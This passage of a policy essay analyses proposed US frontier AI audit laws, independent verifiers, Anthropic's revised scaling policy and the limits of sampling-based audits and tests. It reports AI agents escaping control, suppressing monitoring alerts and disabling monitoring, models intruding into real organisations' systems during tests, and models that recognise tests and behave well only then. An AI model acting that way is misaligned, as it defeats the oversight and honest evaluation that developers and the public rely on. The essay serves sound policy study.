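| Outside check | Compliance audit | Compliance audit and continuing adequacy review |
| Who does it | Any competent third party | For the adequacy review, a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |
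| How often | Every year | Adequacy reports at least every six months |
| First due | One year after enactment | One year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence |

(A company that crosses a threshold later gets at least 90 days.)

The lower tier would cover some companies that the Illinois law does not. A laboratory that has spent $1 billion of its investors' money and earned $60 million in three years would need a federal audit, but its revenue would be far below the $500 million a year that triggers the Illinois duty. The audit closely follows the Illinois model, including the question of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor's right of access expressly includes staff and systems. The penalties are also higher because each day of a violation counts separately, so a breach that lasted a month could cost $30 million.

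The adequacy review is new. An IVO would judge whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", including for models the company uses only internally. It would also report whether the company follows its framework. The bill doesn't expressly require an IVO to test models. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, so the amount of testing would depend on what the government approves.

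Congress would define "acceptable" only in outline. Mitigation would be acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If an IVO expects $50 billion in benefits from a model and sees a 1% chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes on a simple reading of the test. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same company. IVOs would also have to forecast a model's benefits, a task that may not suit safety specialists.

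Three parties would share the job of setting the bar. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements for frameworks and license the IVOs. The developer would write its framework within those requirements, and the IVO would apply the benefits test using the methods in its plan.

### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, its procedure for prescribing fixes, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up as models change. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

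The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who must require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. For compliance auditors, the bill itself bans financial ties and pay that depends on the result, as Illinois does. It has no such explicit ban for IVOs, although each report must include a signed statement that the IVO is free of conflicts as the regulations define them. The developer would still choose which licensed IVO to hire.

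An IVO could lose its licence if it departs seriously from its plan, if its methods become obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives an IVO a good reason to record its doubts.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". It says it takes no money from companies, so its interest in the idea isn't obviously commercial. Similarly, King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensed assessors can update their methods when the models change, while Congress can't easily rewrite detailed technical standards each time.

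The flexibility is an advantage, but the accountability looks weaker, partly because catastrophes are rare. A careless IVO could approve weak safeguards for years before anything happened, and the Under Secretary would need her own evidence to notice. The bill also shields IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where someone was killed or seriously injured and wilful misconduct can be proved. Few firms would take the work without some protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them, but this shield leaves the loss of its licence as the main penalty an IVO faces.

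State legislators have proposed versions of this idea. The 2025 text of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. That defence is a stronger incentive than anything in the FRONTIER Act, which gives developers no immunity. It is also riskier for the public, because a mistaken certificate could weaken a victim's case. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by auditors.

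### OpenAI's partial support

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supports the bill's independent-assessment provision. OpenAI had backed state laws before, but this was the first federal mandate for third-party assessment it had supported. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill.

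OpenAI's support is some evidence that a very large developer thinks it can tolerate an IVO, but not that the IVO's checks would be strict. A company might accept a mandatory assessor because it expects a good report, or because a federal rule would spare it from several state rules.

### Preemption and the bill's prospects

The July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois would then lose its audit requirement, perhaps before the first audit took place. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, and rules on children's safety, state purchasing and how people use AI.

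The broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June had a three-year preemption clause. The July bill's preemption clause is narrower but has no end date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected even to the shorter period. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that a harmonised national approach is what matters. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every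 kind, so it is of almost no use for working out the cost of an audit.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Illinois would have a plausible case that its law is more protective on some points and a weak one on others, since it requires an audit but no adequacy review.

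The bill had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed in September that it had gone to two House committees and no further. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but at the end of November his co-sponsor was still rewriting the bill. If the House and Senate don't pass it before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

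They would do so in a different Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Keith expects Frank Pallone, a Democrat, to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the main claim to jurisdiction over the bill (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). Crowell & Moring sees interest from both parties in frontier safety rules but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Fiefia and Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year.

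### Government review

According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece in the newsletter amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks third-party audits alone are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. The newsletter's own concern is that either auditors or government reviewers could become gatekeepers.

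The idea has a Senate precedent in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a voluntary version already in place, set up by an executive order around the start of June, under which government agencies review new frontier models.

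There are good reasons to give this role to a public body. An agency doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract, and it can use classified intelligence about attackers. It would also be easier to give an agency the power to stop a release, since many people would object to a private firm deciding which products its client's rivals may sell. The decision takes more than technical skill because it involves choosing how much risk the public should bear in exchange for a model's benefits, and voters can at least remove the politicians who oversee an agency.

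The usual objection is that agencies lack the staff and speed to do this. Butler asked at the December panel whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. He wants a more unified federal structure, so he wasn't arguing for leaving the work to private firms. The worry is reasonable, because AI companies pay far more than governments do, and a review that takes months could hold up a model until it was no longer at the frontier.

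But the UK AI Security Institute's record counts against the strongest version of this objection. The institute has tested several generations of frontier models, and its quickest automated tests took days. A government can therefore build a capable testing body if it decides to pay for one, though this record doesn't show that the same body could review every model from every developer by a legal deadline and under threat of legal challenge.

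The government would also need some of the same expertise to license assessors. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs and would then have to judge every element of each applicant's methods. Later, she might have to reproduce an IVO's findings or decide whether its benchmarks had become obsolete. An office without good evaluators would probably approve whatever the applicants proposed. Private assessors could let the government hire fewer people, but it would still need some who can tell a good test from a bad one.

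### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

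The accord accepts either an outside auditor or an outside evaluator. A company could therefore comply by hiring an accounting firm to check its paperwork without ever letting an outsider test its models, or by having its models tested without letting an outsider check its paperwork. The company would decide which of its weaknesses an outsider can look for.

### The case against a mandate

Opponents of mandates worry that compulsory audits would hurt competition. *amuse on X* compares the assessor market to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. The shortage would then work like a ban, because large companies could wait for an assessor while a new laboratory might run out of money first. Schruers makes a more basic objection, similar to NetChoice's in Illinois, that lawmakers should define what an audit measures before requiring one.

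That complaint applies to the adequacy review as much as to the compliance audit. The cost argument is weaker against this bill. Brundage and colleagues put their most basic audit at $300,000 to $600,000. Three of those in 36 months would cost at most $1.8 million, or 0.18% of the $1 billion that a company must spend on AI in that time before the audit duty applies. Staff time and legal risk would add to this, but any company that meets the threshold can afford the fee. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the bill, similarly defends it as covering only a handful of companies and leaving startups alone.

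*amuse on X* concedes that a "garage lab" wouldn't face the licensing system on its first day, but the bottleneck could appear later. Very large developers wouldn't need an IVO until a year after one with spare capacity is licensed, which prevents the worst kind of shortage. After that year, they would all need one, and the first IVO may not have room for all of them. A company that couldn't find an assessor would then risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the market's capacity and independence every year, apparently because of this danger.

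The July text does not require a company to hold back a model until an IVO approves it, so the bridge comparison is also wrong to assume that a developer has to wait for permission. An agency with power to block releases would be a much tighter bottleneck, so the concern about bottlenecks is a better argument against Gottheimer's approach than against the FRONTIER Act.

Voluntary arrangements can also give assessors more access than the law does. METR's access at Anthropic, which began without any statute, is deeper than an Illinois auditor will be able to demand. A company that invites assessors may tell them more than a company whose lawyers check each request against the law.

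Voluntary arrangements have a weakness because they depend on the company even after the assessor finds something. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that developers "probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in". The record of 2026 partly supports him. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

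### What happens after a bad report

Suppose an assessor concludes that a developer's monitoring would probably miss an AI agent trying to escape, but the developer disagrees and carries on. What anyone can do about it depends a lot on whether licensed assessors, government or the companies set the bar.

| Route | What the developer must do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal compliance audit finds a broken promise | Publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Federal or participating state attorneys general can seek up to $1 million a day and a court order |
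| IVO finds inadequate safeguards | Answer in writing within 14 days and publish a redacted report within 30 | The Under Secretary can order another assessment |
| IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Obey any emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the model |
| Mandatory government review | Submit the model | The agency can stop a release only if the statute gives it that power |
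| White House accord | Nothing that a court can enforce | The board, customers and the press can apply pressure |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The developer then describes what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes, and the IVO has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the IVO says no, the bill itself does not require the developer to do more. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create that requirement, but the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may only mean corrections by IVOs.

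This gives companies an incentive to promise less. A company that fails to provide the strong monitoring it promised has broken its framework and faces daily fines, while one that promised weak monitoring and delivered it might only have to explain itself. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks could reduce the difference, if she sets them high enough.

Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to have more ways of making companies close gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Under the bill's emergency power, an IVO that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then halt a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Anyone who breaks an order risks a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and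 ten years in prison if the breach is wilful.

The bill's careless definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" leaves unclear how early the Secretary could act. It defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the *risk* has to be present, not the disaster, so a model with any material risk might qualify today. A court could easily reject that reading because it makes "imminent" almost meaningless. Until somebody settles the point, a cautious Secretary would probably wait longer than Fathom would like, and an aggressive one could threaten companies with a shutdown over ordinary shortcomings.

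The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from improvised bans, but it would leave the government without other tools if the procedure proved too slow. The Secretary could, however, skip advance notice when the danger leaves no time for it.

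The European Commission can already order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and it does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The case tests what a state can do when there has been no compulsory audit or licensed assessor. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring to protect the public.

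The suit relies on old, general laws. Its two grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance because it puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), and the state says OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive.

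None of these accounts mentions a claim under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which was already in force. The Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the case, but the reported claims don't depend on one. The older laws may suit the state better, since SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it earned from the risky ones.

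If the plaintiff wins, a judge will have helped to set the safety standard. Nuisance law has no capability thresholds or list of required safeguards, so the court would have to decide what counts as adequate containment of an experimental model using only the evidence and expert witnesses. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs a similar job, but the court would do it after the harm, for one company, and possibly after years of argument.

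The state has also had trouble getting the facts. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI has stonewalled him. According to the complaint, the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Bonta's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims.

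An audit report from before the attack could have helped either side, depending on what it found about OpenAI's controls. Without one, Bonta relies partly on what OpenAI has chosen to disclose. He cites its October report that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers will notice that OpenAI's disclosures gave the state evidence, and they may disclose less where disclosure is voluntary.

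The suit would probably survive the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, because nuisance and unfair-competition law apply to every kind of business. A court order to contain experimental models more securely also seems to fall outside the three subjects the clause reserves for federal law. But if Bonta asked the judge to impose an outside auditor on OpenAI, the company could argue that Congress had taken that remedy away from the states.

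## Does following its own framework make a developer safe enough?

Passing a compliance audit shows that a developer followed its own safety framework. Because the developer wrote that framework and can change it, the public may learn very little about risk from the result.

### Compliance and risk in an invented case

Imagine a developer called Alder with two rules in its framework. If a new model succeeds in at least 80% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, Alder may sell it only to vetted customers. The safety team must also send the test results to the board within a week. Suppose security experts would set the limit at 40%, because a model that good could help a small gang break into hospital computer systems.

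| | Risk is acceptable | Risk is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder follows its framework** | The model succeeds in 5% of the attacks. The board gets the results on time, and Alder sells the model to anyone. | The model succeeds in 70%. The board gets the results on time, and Alder sells the model to anyone, as its framework allows. |
| **Alder breaks its framework** | The model succeeds in 5%. The board gets the results three weeks late. | The model succeeds in 85%. Alder sells it to anyone because it has already announced a launch date. |

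A compliance auditor would pass the 70% model and would fail the 5% model, which is far less dangerous, because its results arrived late. An independent evaluator would confirm the 70% result, which is still below Alder's 80% threshold. Only an adequacy reviewer would object that the threshold is too high, and she would need the evaluator's result to know that this matters for the 70% model.

The problem with the 85% model is easier to catch. The auditor would find that nobody vetted the customers, and the evaluator would find that a model on general sale exceeds the threshold. Only the auditor would notice that the board received the results late. The delay did no harm this time, but it may be a sign that the company is careless about other things.

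In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the deadline. It had also run some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all of its lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe about the three-day delay, but the weak elicitation could have hidden dangerous capabilities.

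The value of a compliance finding depends on how likely the framework is to be adequate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer who follows an adequate framework keeps risk acceptable 95% of the time, and one who follows an inadequate framework does so 50% of the time. A reader who thinks Alder's framework has a 30% chance of being adequate should then put the chance of acceptable risk after a clean audit at about 64% (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5). This calculation already assumes that the auditor makes no mistakes, so a better auditor wouldn't raise the figure. An adequacy review that raised the reader's 30% to 90% would raise the chance of acceptable risk to about 90%.

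### Ratings of twelve frameworks

Real frameworks have large gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. They did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk.

The assessment scored each developer's framework against 65 criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Developers could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully their framework covered it. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others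 checked all the scores for consistency. The overall score is a weighted average.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that copied the best clause any company had written on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting clauses that others have already written.

Several developers promised little outside checking:

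| Developer | Overall score | Score for outside audit and review | What the framework offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | Roughly annual outside review of procedural compliance |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework |
| G42 | 24% | 90% | Annual outside compliance audit, plus expert advice on assessments |
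| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | Possible use of outside reviewers |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | Outside security tests and red-teaming |

Commitments to outside evaluation were weaker still. No developer scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or help design its capability tests. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting outsiders repeat those tests, but both kept the choice of whether to do so. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. (Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's findings, but in an agreement with METR.)

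No developer stated how much risk it would accept, which is the most awkward gap for an adequacy reviewer. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. No developer showed in advance that the safeguards it attaches to each threshold would keep risk within a stated limit. A reviewer therefore has to use her own definition of "acceptable" to judge whether a framework would keep risk acceptable.

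These scores are limited evidence of danger. A score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic has a 34% chance of being safe, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational. They read only the frameworks, so the scores would be too low for a company that does more than it writes down and too high for one that breaks its commitments. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

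Developers also get credit under the criteria for having a process, even a bad one. Alder would earn credit for its precise 80% threshold even though that threshold is dangerous. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones, because a framework with no stated limit on risk clearly lacks something, while one that covers every criterion could still set bad limits.

Rankings also depend on what the raters count. SaferAI gave Meta 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind. But AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's ranking.

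### How Anthropic changed its standard

The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which Anthropic replaced on 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind.

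In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that pledge. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but moved stronger measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

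Suppose Anthropic builds a model, concludes that the risk is unacceptably high, and releases it anyway because its rivals are about to release something similar. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, an auditor could have checked whether the safeguards required at that threshold were in place and, if they weren't, reported that Anthropic had broken the policy's central promise.

She might have run into two obstacles. Anthropic had barely defined the safeguards above ASL-3, so she would have had little to check a more dangerous model against. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

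Under the current version, the auditor would mostly check paperwork. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires a risk report that acknowledges the danger, compares Anthropic with its competitors and explains why the benefits justify going ahead. If the comparison played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic could meet all these requirements without making the model any less dangerous.

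Anthropic would still have to delay in two situations involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and it is clear that no competitor is close. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. An auditor could check whether Anthropic considered these conditions, but whether they are met depends heavily on the company's judgement of its rivals.

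The audit Anthropic promises is even narrower. Both versions of its framework provide for a roughly annual outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so even under version 2.2 the reviewer wouldn't necessarily have judged whether the safeguards worked.

The new policy does give outsiders more to examine. The risk reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and in some cases outside experts must read a nearly complete version and publish any disagreement with its reasoning. This comes close to an adequacy review, but Anthropic must commission the outside experts only if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review.

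Anthropic has also changed rules shortly before they might have applied. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public got some of the same analysis. But an auditor could have found Anthropic fully compliant on both dates without telling readers that it had removed the next demanding requirement.

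### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them couldn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

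Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, especially in Washington. Third, no company could meet the most demanding requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that if it paused while careless developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

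Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. A compliance auditor would then have passed Anthropic every year against a framework that still appeared to contain a promise to pause.

Williams and Freund eventually came to accept the change for a similar reason. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to admit a constraint than to maintain a promise nobody will honour. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

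Others feel misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to read the old policy as a binding commitment, although Anthropic could always revise it. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company will now rely on arguments that it judges reasonable itself. The collective problem Anthropic describes is real, but it doesn't make a compliance finding more reassuring. If competition stops a company from keeping risk acceptable, the company can follow its framework perfectly and still be too dangerous.

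### Do audits expose vague promises or reward them?

Defenders of compliance audits can accept all this and still argue that audits improve the standard over time. Homewood and colleagues suggest that auditors could list the clauses that are too vague to check. Repeated audits should also make it harder for a company to quietly weaken its promises.

This is partly true, but outsiders can find many of the problems without an auditor by reading the documents. Stelling and colleagues noticed that between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to outside red-team tests of its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by an example, a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, but replaced this with substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

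Stelling and colleagues note that, without an explanation for a change in wording, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is lowering its standards. An auditor with access to internal records could find out why the wording changed, including whether staff had warned that the company was about to break the old rule. She could also grade this year's conduct against last year's framework, which would show whether the company passed only because it had changed the framework. Homewood and colleagues' scheme doesn't include that comparison, but adding it would take little work.

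The counter-argument is that audits, like the fines in the FRONTIER Act, give companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to testing every three months breaks that commitment if it tests three days late, but it could hardly break a commitment to test "regularly."

Anthropic's behaviour is mildly consistent with this. After it disclosed the late evaluations in 2024, it extended the interval to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The extension was reasonable because the short deadline encouraged rushed tests, and Anthropic also promised to track compliance better. In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues considered the voluntary RSP more comprehensive. If Anthropic's fuller commitments stay in the RSP, a future Illinois auditor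 may mostly examine the less comprehensive document. Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures, so the separation doesn't show that it wanted to avoid scrutiny.

However, xAI and Google DeepMind both made their promises vaguer even though Stelling and colleagues gave them almost no credit for commitments to outside audits, so audits can't be the main cause of vagueness. Anthropic and G42, the two companies that had committed to outside compliance reviews, came first and third in the ratings. That isn't strong support for audits, since companies with good frameworks may be more willing to invite auditors, and a company behind the frontier may find it easy to make ambitious promises because it rarely has to act on them.

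Clear promises also give a company a reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed a threshold, if crossing it would force the company to pause or spend heavily on security. Williams and Freund report this incentive as one of the justifications for version 3.0. An auditor who checks only that the right committee met and signed the decision would miss a generous reading of the test results, but an outside evaluator might catch it.

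Developers have less incentive to write vague frameworks if an outside body sets minimum contents for frameworks or judges the framework itself, as the FRONTIER Act's adequacy tier would for the largest developers. Without either, compliance audits are still useful for developers that have already made specific promises. They do little about developers that haven't, and fines for breaking promises could make those developers even less willing to make specific ones.

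### What evidence would settle the dispute

Following its own framework is not enough to make a developer safe, whatever further evidence shows, because the 70% model in Alder's case could arise however good the auditor is. We don't yet know whether audits make frameworks better or vaguer.

Researchers could test whether audits make developers' promises vaguer when the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Stelling and colleagues use a fixed scoring method so that they can compare later versions of the same framework. If the audited companies' promises become less specific while those of exempt developers don't, the critics will have good evidence. The comparison would be rough, since there are few exempt developers and they differ from the audited ones in other ways. Researchers would also need scores from before 2028, because companies may rewrite their frameworks while preparing for the first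 audit.

After each serious incident, investigators could also check whether the developer was following its framework at the time. If most incidents happen at companies that broke their own rules, compliance audits address the main problem, but if most happen at companies that followed them, the rules are too weak. Investigators could start with the Hugging Face attack. California alleges that OpenAI violated its own policies, but if OpenAI did follow them, an auditor could have visited the week before the attack and correctly reported that the company was in compliance.

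## How much does a clean audit or test result show?

An auditor at a large AI company can't read every log, and an evaluator can't try every request that a model will receive. Each checks a sample and, if they find nothing wrong, infers something about the rest. The size of the sample limits what they can infer, even if the check is otherwise perfect.

### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose a fraction p of a company's records show a breach of its framework, and an auditor picks n records at random. Each one has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians ask which value of p would make such a clean sample a one-in-twenty event:

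(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The 95% upper bound on the breach rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. An evaluator can use the same formula, with n as the number of test runs and p as the share of runs in which the model fails, for instance by helping with an attack.

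If the auditor checks 59 records and finds no exceptions, the upper bound on the company's exception rate is 5%. This means that if the rate were 5% or higher, she would draw a sample this clean at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 5%.

An evaluator who wants to show that the failure rate is below 1% needs 299 runs without a failure. A 1% failure rate would still allow 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, she would need about three million clean runs. At $168 per run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and three million would cost about $500 million.

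Auditors can often avoid sampling error because there are few enough items to check them all. If a company released six models last year, the auditor can read all six release reviews. An evaluator cannot test every case, since nobody can list all the ways people will use a model.

Rare failures are hard to find even in records that already exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Reading 299 of those runs at random would have given about a 1.3% chance of seeing any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reading around 55,000. Anthropic went through all of the runs and identified every incident by the day after it started, which must have taken a lot of automated reading. Software that reads every run can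 clearly do better than sampling, as long as it can recognise the failures.

### What a clean sample takes for granted

The auditor's 5% is valid only if the records are complete and she sampled them at random. The evaluator's 1% is valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and if the tests resemble what users ask of it.

Both also have to recognise failures. If they notice only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to roughly 3/(n × d). If a grader misses half the failures, 299 clean runs give a bound of 2% instead of 1%.

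The same formula applies to a model that can tell when someone is testing it. If the model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only a tenth of its ordinary failures can show up. An evaluator who sees 299 clean runs can then put an upper bound of only 10% on its failure rate in ordinary use, or 100,000 failures in a million uses. Running ten times as many tests would make up for this if the tests the model doesn't recognise are otherwise typical, but more tests wouldn't help if it recognised all of them.

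### Can models tell?

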